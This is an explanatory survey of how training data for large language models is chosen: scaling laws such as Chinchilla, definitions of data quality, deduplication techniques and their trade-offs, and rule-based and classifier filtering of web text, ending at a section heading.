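# Data quality versus data quantity in training AI models, and the role of human feedback

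## Training stages, scaling laws and the meaning of data quality

Developers can improve the text a large language model learns from by collecting more of it or by collecting better text. These aims often conflict, because most methods of raising quality discard some of the text. Developers face the same choice after the main training run, when people write example answers for the model or say which of its answers they prefer, and the developers must choose between many quick judgements and fewer careful ones.

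Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some tokens, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities with adjustable numbers called parameters. Recent models have from a few billion to more than a trillion of them. During training, a program runs real text through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are on text held out of training. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so an average loss of 2 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 14%. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

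Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, since each uses its own tokenizer to split text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a Korean-focused model, gives the size of the model's training text as 12.5 trillion tokens. The tokenizers of other recent models would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

### From raw text to an assistant

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the clearest view of the process comes from fully open projects. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. These are the amounts behind its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think:

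| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text on mathematics, code and general knowledge | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with answers to imitate | About 2.27 million examples |
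| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or another model can score | About 105,000 prompts |

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a huge collection of text. Midtraining continues this on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection, so developers already combine the two approaches by emphasizing quantity first and quality second. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes initial training on 10 trillion tokens of broad text. The developers then filtered the same corpus again at a much higher quality threshold and trained on what was left for another trillion tokens.

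A pretrained model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference training then teaches it which answers are better than others. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The Olmo team instead used direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. No one compared the answers in these pairs. The team took the "better" answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "worse" one from a model with 0.6 billion, and relied on the gap in ability to make the labels right.

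Other recent open models follow a similar order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens and midtraining on about 100 billion. The model was then trained on example answers, on preference pairs and with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining on 32 to 33 trillion tokens. Its developers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, and merged them into one model.

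Post-training may need so little data because a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training only brings them out. This is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes it testable by measuring the length of the shortest program that makes a given model perform well at a task, counting any training examples or parameter changes stored in the program. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Reaching a model's best performance typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes before post-training, and a far shorter one afterwards. Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training. Both findings can be true, since a few kilobytes may be enough to bring out most of an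 ability, while the last few points of performance may require much more.

### The case for quantity

The systematic case for scale begins with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls along a power law, so each doubling of one resource cuts the loss by a fixed proportion, as long as nothing else holds the model back. The cut was 5% for parameters and about 6% for data. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most large models of the next two years, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, were trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of their size.

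Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the training schedule. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Their own fitted formula, now known by the name of their model, Chinchilla, is

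$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The size term A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and the data term B/D^b the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Compute is about 6ND. Running a token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

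Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, and its predicted loss is about 1.94. Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens reduces the data term to 0.134, which lowers the loss by 0.029, and doubles the training compute. Doubling the data again lowers the loss by only 0.024. Halving the data term requires nearly twelve times the data.

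Small differences in loss can matter a lot. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the same formula gives a loss of 1.99, which is 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's at about the same compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

The published constants were wrong, but the advice still held. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, doubling Chinchilla's data lowers the loss by 0.017 rather than 0.029. Doubling its parameters lowers the loss by almost exactly the same amount, as expected for a model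 near the best balance of the two. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group had used 20; the corrected constants imply about 20.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another ambiguity in how the original paper counted parameters. The possible counts differ by up to 15.2%, but the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 under all of them. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) critiques the most popular of the three original fitting methods, which fits a parabola to the losses of different-sized models trained with equal compute. It finds systematic errors when researchers extrapolate from these fits, so a ratio estimated from a few small runs may be unreliable.

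Hardly any developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers also pay every time someone uses the model. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included the compute for that use, about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. In one example, a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use saves 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. They also trained 47 models to see whether small models stop improving as training data increases. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though long runs gained less than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict.

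The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 per parameter counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 670 counting only the 49 billion it uses for any one token. Developers want far more text than they did in 2020, so the supply of good text is a constraint.

### What a token count leaves out

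In the Chinchilla formula, D is the number of training tokens, so a page of spam counts as much as a page of a chemistry textbook with the same number of tokens. The quality of the text is reflected only in the formula's constants, which were fitted to one particular dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on web pages and on computer code. They found nearly the same split of compute between model size and data, and took their results to be independent of the dataset for a single pass over the text. Even so, a token from one dataset may improve a model much more than a token from another. The best split may also depend somewhat on data quality, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

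Even the early scaling experiments used filtered text. Kaplan and colleagues trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had received at least three points, a rough sign that people found them interesting or useful. Hoffmann's group guessed that ever larger datasets would help only if their quality was high.

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add quality to the formula by replacing the data term with B/(D^b Q^g). Q is 1 for perfectly clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse, and the exponent g sets how much quality matters. The formula is based on the idea of effective sample size, which is that a large noisy dataset carries as much usable information as some smaller clean one. When they added controlled noise to translation data and web text, at three dataset sizes and seven levels of quality, loss rose predictably as Q fell.

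People who say that curation matters more than scale tend to conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that better data saves compute, because a model reaches the same loss with fewer tokens or fewer parameters. The stronger claim is that training on less data can produce a better model, even when the developer has enough compute to train on all the available data.

Suppose a tenth of a dataset of size D is corrupt and the developer can delete exactly that tenth. If effective data is proportional to Q, the dataset's effective size is 0.9D both before and after the deletion, so the developer saves a tenth of the compute but the model doesn't improve. If effective data is proportional to the square of Q, the effective size rises from 0.81D to 0.9D and the model improves. Subramanyam and colleagues derive roughly the first relationship for simple random noise and roughly the second for wrong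 labels. The strong form therefore depends on whether bad text is merely useless or actively misleads the model. It also depends on how much good text a filter deletes along with the bad, and real filters are never as accurate as the one in this example.

Comparisons between finished models give only loose evidence about data quality. Olmo 3.1 Think, an extended version of the 32-billion-parameter model, comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on many tests, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It scores 96.2 against Qwen's 95.4 on a mathematics benchmark, but 57.5 against 67.3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Careful data may explain part of this result, but Olmo also benefited indirectly from Qwen's larger training run, because the "better" answers in its preference pairs came from the same Qwen model and many of its example answers came from a related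 one.

Surveys of the field still make fairly broad claims for data quality. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) holds that careful curation at a smaller scale can rival training on much larger, noisier collections. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) makes a more restrained claim that is probably closer to the truth for pretraining. It argues that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text in bulk, and that a tiny "golden" collection makes poor pretraining data because it lacks variety.

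### What "quality" means

People mean at least six different things by "good data", and a dataset can be good in one sense and bad in another. A single number Q is convenient for a formula but doesn't capture these differences.

The most basic meaning of data quality is freedom from noise, such as garbled characters or leftover text from a web page's menus. Correct labelling is a separate requirement, because a fluent, well-formatted answer is still bad data if it is labelled the better of two answers when it is the worse. Subramanyam and colleagues show that, in a simple two-way classification task, a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped at random carries only as much usable information as a correctly labelled dataset 64% of its size. Models tolerate some kinds of error better, and the survey cites experiments in which low or moderate noise in worked reasoning did little harm.

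Factual accuracy is another distinct aspect of data quality, since a well-written article can be false. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) proposes eleven ratings for pretraining text and puts clarity of language and factual correctness in separate groups.

A model can also improve on other measures without becoming safer. Chinchilla and Gopher trained on nearly the same mixture of text, and Chinchilla predicts text better, but its output was no less toxic. When Hoffmann's group sampled 25,000 passages from Chinchilla and scored them for toxic language, the average was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher.

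Diversity is a property of a whole collection, so a filter that scores documents one at a time can easily reduce it. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) examined a popular filter for web text and found that it seems to favour prose over code-related text. The best overall results came from adding back code-related text chosen by a diversity-based method.

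Relevance to the task may be the hardest part of data quality to capture in a general score. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) tested how well automatic quality scores predict a model's results after fine-tuning on medical, financial and legal data. For one widely used score, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.68, depending on the field and the model. For some scores, the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others, and in the negative cases a developer who relied on the score would have picked the worse data.

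Developers can't determine a dataset's quality just by inspecting the text, so they usually judge it by the model it produces. They fix the architecture and the number of training tokens, train one small model on each candidate dataset, and compare the models on a set of benchmarks. Comparing loss alone works only if all the models are tested on the same held-out text, because a filter that keeps only simple, repetitive documents makes the next word easier to predict without making the model more useful.

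The ranking then depends on which tests the developer picks. When the Olmo team added 100,000 or fewer examples of precise instructions to a basic fine-tuning mix, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while the score on one coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The ranking also depends on how the data is used. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) compares two filtered web datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 53.4% on MMLU when pretrained on DCLM and 42.9% when pretrained on FineWeb-Edu. When a finished model could look things up in the datasets, FineWeb-Edu was slightly ahead, at 75.2% to DCLM's 74.5%.

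The same answer can harm a model at one training stage and improve it at the next. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen 3 made their model worse, but preference training that paired this reasoning with even weaker answers improved it.

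## Removing duplicate text

Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, can discard useful information, because the number of copies of a page is a clue to how good the page is. This drawback emerged in later experiments. Early ones mostly supported the view that deduplication loses nothing, since a second copy of a page contains nothing new, while other filters discard text that a model could have learned from.

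### Why the web repeats itself

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, attribute duplicate text on the web to aggregators, mirror sites and pages built from templates. They built FineWeb from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open pretraining datasets. A page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of snapshots, so the archive adds more duplicates.

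In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found the same news report on several sites with slightly different openings, and travel pages that differed only in place names, dates and the number of flights. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

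Pages that are otherwise different also share passages. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus and then counted identical lines in the remaining text. Lines that occurred more than 20 times still made up 11% of that text. The most frequent passages were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while those with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts.

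The share of duplicate text grows with the size of the crawl. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) examined versions of the DCLM web dataset built from different numbers of crawl files. Near copies made up 33% of a smaller version and 83% of one built from twenty times as many files. At those rates, twenty times as many files yield only about five times as many distinct documents.

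### What copies do to a model

Duplicate text wastes compute, since a model usually learns less from rereading a page than from reading a new one. It also makes the model more likely to repeat its training data word for word. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 before and after deduplication and had them generate text without a prompt. When a model had made one pass over the original data, 1.9% of the tokens it generated belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched the training data. Deduplication cut this to between 0.14% and 0.19%. It also shrank the datasets they studied by up to 19%, and the resulting models generally predicted ordinary held-out text at least as well.

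Models' memorisation of a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. This matters for privacy because an attacker can generate a lot of text and use statistical tests to guess which parts come from the training data. Those tests did little better than chance on passages that occurred only once. A model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about one-twentieth as much of its training text as a model trained on the original data.

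Deduplication is only a partial defence against memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that it helps, but notes that no method catches every copy, partly because duplicates can reasonably be defined in different ways. Lee and colleagues add that passwords and medical records should not be in training data at all, however rarely they occur.

Duplication can also put test material in the training data. C4's training data contained near copies of 4.6% of its held-out documents, and for RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 14%. If a model has memorised such text, its test scores overstate its ability. Transformer-XL, an older language model, had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 10.1 on held-out sentences with near copies in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. Lee and colleagues also cite an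 audit that found up to 14.4% of the test examples for some standard benchmark tasks word for word in C4.

### When a small repeated fraction does the most harm

Even a little repeated data can do surprising damage, depending on how often it is repeated. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of a small subset, whose size they varied. A model with 800 million parameters performed worst when 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, which made it about as good as a model half its size trained without repeated data.

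Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny one thousands of times did little harm. The worst case lay in between, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect this is because the model can still memorise the subset but uses much of its capacity to do so. Repetition most damaged the models' ability to copy from context, which the researchers tested with a single paragraph pasted eleven times in a row. With 3% of tokens repeated, the models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their general loss matched that of models only about 13% smaller. The repetition also weakened induction heads, the internal circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

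Hernandez's group trained every model on the same number of tokens, which came to 125 per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model and far more for the smaller ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on models with 34 to 344 million parameters, with training lengths scaled to model size, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Copies again made up 10% of the tokens. Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of a run without repetition.

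Small differences in loss take a lot of compute to make up. For the 344-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, the worst pattern of repetition raised the loss by only about 0.08. A run without repetition would have reached the same loss with 67% of the compute, so a third of the compute was wasted, although only a tenth of the tokens were copies. For the smallest model, 19% was wasted. These percentages are less certain than the peak itself, because the conversion from loss to compute depends on a curve fitted to just six runs.

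For larger models, the most harmful repetition involved fewer repeats of a larger subset. It was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. Extending the fitted trend to 7 billion parameters would put the most harmful number at about eight repeats, and text on the web is commonly copied that many times. However, a 7-billion-parameter model is twenty times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and the trend can't continue indefinitely because it would eventually predict less than one repeat.

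### How developers find copies

Comparing every pair of documents is infeasible, because a billion documents form about 5 × 10^17 pairs. Practical methods sort or group the text so that likely copies end up together.

Exact hashing is the simplest way to remove duplicates. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and identical texts produce the same number. A program hashes each document, groups documents with the same number and keeps one from each group. This takes little compute, but changing a single character gives a document a different hash. Wang and colleagues hash passages instead of whole documents. They first replace numbers such as dates and prices with placeholders so that variants of one template match. Their method still misses repeated text that runs across the points where they split the documents.

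Suffix arrays find repeated passages wherever they begin and end. Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one long sequence and alphabetically sort every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end. For the word "banana" the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The repeated string "ana" begins two suffixes, which sorting places next to each other. A program can therefore find every repeated passage in a dataset by comparing each suffix in the sorted list with the next. Lee and colleagues removed repeats of 50 tokens or more, which made up 7% of C4.

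The array needs about 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens. Developers therefore usually split a large corpus into parts and process each separately, which leaves copies in different parts undetected.

MinHash finds documents that are similar but not identical. It treats a document as the set of its n-grams, often all its sequences of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two documents is their Jaccard index, the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both documents combined. A page of 204 words has 200 such sequences if none repeats, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 195 sequences out of 205, so s is 0.95. Six changes spread through the page lower s to 0.74.

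To estimate s with little computation, a program applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Each distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest value overall, and the documents' smallest values match exactly when a shared sequence produces it. The chance of a match is therefore s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature.

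Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing all the signatures. The program divides each one into b bands of r values and files the document under the contents of each band. Two documents become a match if they agree on every value in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability s^r, and they fail to agree on any band with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

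Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 values in 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity s | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Both settings are meant to catch pairs above roughly the same similarity, but the one with 80 times as many values separates copies from non-copies much more sharply. The setting with fewer values misses nearly a quarter of pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and matches one in twenty pairs at 0.5, even though those documents differ substantially. Chains of matches cause more errors. If documents A and B both match C, Penedo's program groups all three and keeps only one, even if A and B are not similar enough to match each other.

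None of these methods would detect a translation or a thorough paraphrase. Embedding-based methods are designed to detect both. They use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, sorts the embeddings into clusters, compares items only within each cluster and removes those that are too close to another. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using this procedure on video with 10,000 clusters. If the clusters were equal in size, this would cut the number of comparisons about 10,000-fold. The procedure removed about 30% of the training data.

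For web text, *CuraWeb* (2026) follows n-gram matching with an embedding-based pass. Some clusters in that second pass held hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst of them 99.96% were duplicates. Existing systems typically remove everything above a fixed similarity, such as 0.95. *CuraWeb* instead uses a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, to avoid deleting technical documents that merely resemble each other.

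### What counts as a copy depends on the model

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that no fixed threshold for duplicates can be right, because more documents act as duplicates for a strong model than for a weak one. They took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, the translation's gradient was much closer to the original's, so the translation taught the model less that was new.

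Larger datasets also contain more near-equivalent documents. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated dataset and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, this distance shrank at a predictable rate as the sample grew. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a dataset of model-written text, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that sample size.

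They summarise the effect as an effective number of documents:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here n is the number of documents a model trains on, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is how far, from 0 to 1, the model treats two versions of one meaning as the same. Suppose n and K are both 100 million, and the documents are drawn at random, so some meanings recur. A weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the benefit of about 91 million independent documents, while a strong model with ρ = 0.9 gets the benefit of only 53 million from the same data.

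The direct evidence for harm is weaker. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough for paraphrases to act like exact copies, so they used exact repeats as a pessimistic stand-in. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on random draws from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools hardly hurt the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. A developer who tests a dataset only on small models could therefore miss the problem. It is still unknown whether paraphrases harm a very large model nearly as much as exact copies do.

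### When deduplication makes a dataset worse

Although the findings above favor removing as many copies as possible, Penedo and colleagues gained little when they first tried it. They processed the 96 snapshots from newest to oldest and deleted any document that matched one they had already kept, which left 4 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of those tokens, scored barely better than one trained on data with all the duplicates left in.

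To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that survived, and another on 171 billion tokens of the deleted text, after removing duplicates within it. The deleted text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. The order of processing probably explains this, since an old page survived only if no later snapshot contained anything like it. Much of what was left from 2013 was text nobody had kept online or reposted.

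Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better results. They suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing copies of text that appears hundreds of thousands of times, and that doing the same for text with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

Fang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They chose 138 billion tokens from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives a normalised average over 22 tasks, and the score on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%:

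| Selection | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates everywhere, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first selection preserved the dataset's natural proportion of duplicates and did worst by far, so training on the same documents repeatedly does hurt. Yet plain random sampling beat deduplication. Random sampling here keeps each document with a probability of 3.6%. A page with ten copies therefore has a 31% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, more than eight times the chance for a page with only one copy, but only a 5% chance of appearing more than once. Deduplicating first removes this advantage, because every page then has the same chance of being selected.

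The advantage is useful only if much-copied pages are good, and the last row of the table suggests that they are in DCLM. That selection discarded over 96% of the documents and still got a higher average than random sampling. This wouldn't work on a raw crawl, where the wedding sentence from C4 would rank near the top. DCLM contains only the 10% of a cleaner dataset that a classifier scored highest. Once a filter has removed most of the spam, many of the remaining copies probably exist because people thought the page worth reposting.

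The size of the effect is less certain. When Fang and colleagues used another group's deduplicated version of DCLM, the 22-task average was 43.6 rather than 41.7. With 12-billion-parameter models, that version trailed the original by 1.7 points on the 22 tasks and by only 1.5 on MMLU. The gap of nearly 14 points on MMLU in the table is probably due more to the models only just beginning to do better than guessing than to deduplication. Deduplication also matters more when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. After ten epochs on a limited sample, the deduplicated version was slightly ahead on the 22 tasks, at 49.5 to 49.0, though still behind on MMLU.

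The newest results match earlier ones for whole documents, but not for passages. Wang and colleagues started with 6.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, and trained each model on 295 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicate documents across the whole collection left 1.01 trillion tokens and lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 51.89 to 51.51. Also removing repeated passages raised the score to 52.14 when they kept one copy of each, and to 52.90 when the number of copies depended on the passage's length and frequency. That rule aims to keep about a dozen copies of a short line that occurs 33 times, but only one copy of a passage that occurs hundreds of times or is longer than 512 characters. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but all four methods that removed repeated passages scored higher than the two that kept them.

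Developers can also use the number of copies to choose documents. Fang and colleagues ranked the documents in DCLM by copy count and by classifier score, and gave each document the worse of its two ranks. Training on one copy of each top-ranked document gave the best result, 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, including duplicates, one copy of each document was no longer enough to fill the training run. The best selection used up to five copies of the documents with the highest classifier scores and fewer copies of the rest. A model trained on this selection scored 41.2, compared with 34.1 when the duplicates were left as they were.

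## Filtering web text with rules and classifiers

The number of copies of a page is a useful sign of quality only after a filter has removed most of the spam. Filters evaluate the text itself, using hand-written rules about length, punctuation and repetition, or classifiers, which are small models that give each page a quality score. In experiments that varied only the data, adding a good classifier to the rules improved models considerably. Classifiers mostly don't work by finding text that resembles a set of good examples, though many developers assumed they did.

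### From a web page to a training document

Common Crawl stores web pages both as raw HTML and as ready-made plain text, which still contains menus and other leftovers. Extracting the text from the HTML takes more computation, and most older open datasets used the ready-made text instead. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on each kind of text after applying the same rules to both. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, models trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7 across 22 tasks, while those trained on text from two extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

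A blocklist then removes pages by their web address. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used a list of 4.6 million domains, plus a score for suspicious words in the address, to remove pornography, gambling and fraud. They found that common blocklists included popular blogging platforms, so such a list could wrongly remove the knife post. Simple lists of bad words can also block medical and legal pages.

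Next, a language classifier estimates how likely the page is to be in English. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues required a score of at least 0.65, while *CuraWeb* describes a threshold of 0.5.

The remaining pages then go through the rules, many of which DeepMind first used on Gopher's training data. In their usual form, the rules remove a page if it has 50 words or fewer, more than one symbol for every ten words, or too small a share of letters. They also remove pages with hardly any stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), since these pages are probably lists of keywords. Other rules remove pages that keep repeating the same lines or phrases.

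Some pipelines also check individual lines and sentences. RefinedWeb's rules delete lines such as "3 likes" and drop the whole page if those lines make up more than 5% of it. The rules in *MADLAD-400* (2023), which the Olmo team adopted, mark a sentence as questionable if it has under 20 or over 500 characters, or if more than half its words start with a capital letter. They remove a page if over 20% of its sentences are questionable or if it has fewer than five sentences. The knife post passes all these checks, but a shop page made up of product names and prices would fail several.

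Finally, a classifier scores the page, and the developer keeps it if the score is above a threshold. Ettinger and colleagues published the number of documents left at each stage for the web pages in Olmo 3, which came from 104 Common Crawl snapshots:

| After this stage | Documents left | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Address, length, symbol, repetition, language and sentence rules | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
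| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

In the last step, the Olmo team sorted the documents into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, and took more text from the higher tiers instead of using a single threshold.

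Other pipelines keep different shares. RefinedWeb kept 48% of documents after the address and language checks, 23% after the rules and about 12% after deduplication. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens after its first rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after further rules. Its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion. The effect of a single rule also depends on what ran before it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, when each was applied alone, DataComp-LM's English filter left 28.2% of the tokens and its repetition filter left 45.3%.

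### How well the rules work

Rules take little compute to run, but they discard a lot of good text. One rule used to build the C4 dataset deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time, this rule gave the largest improvement on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but it removed about 30% of the tokens.

They then searched for rules that would remove less text. They computed over 50 statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, and drew 16 candidate rules from the statistics that differed most. They trained a model with each rule and kept the three that helped most. Together, these three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. One of them, a milder punctuation rule, removes a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in a punctuation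 mark.

Filtering rules that help one dataset can harm another. When Penedo and colleagues applied RefinedWeb's rules to other datasets, the accuracy of models trained on C4 rose by 0.5 points, but it fell by 0.4 points for a 2022 version of OSCAR, another web dataset. They had to adjust two rules for The Pile because those rules would have deleted its books and code.

Rules written for ordinary prose are most likely to wrongly remove documents on mathematics and science, because formulas contain many symbols and few letters. *CuraWeb* started with 39.1 billion documents, of which the usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion. Its developers removed five rules, loosened three others and let documents on mathematics, science and code skip the rules entirely, which left 34.2 billion. A classifier then removed documents with poor writing, incoherent or incomplete text, or unsafe content, leaving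 23.2 billion. At least 10 billion of these would have failed the usual rules.

### Experiments that vary only the data

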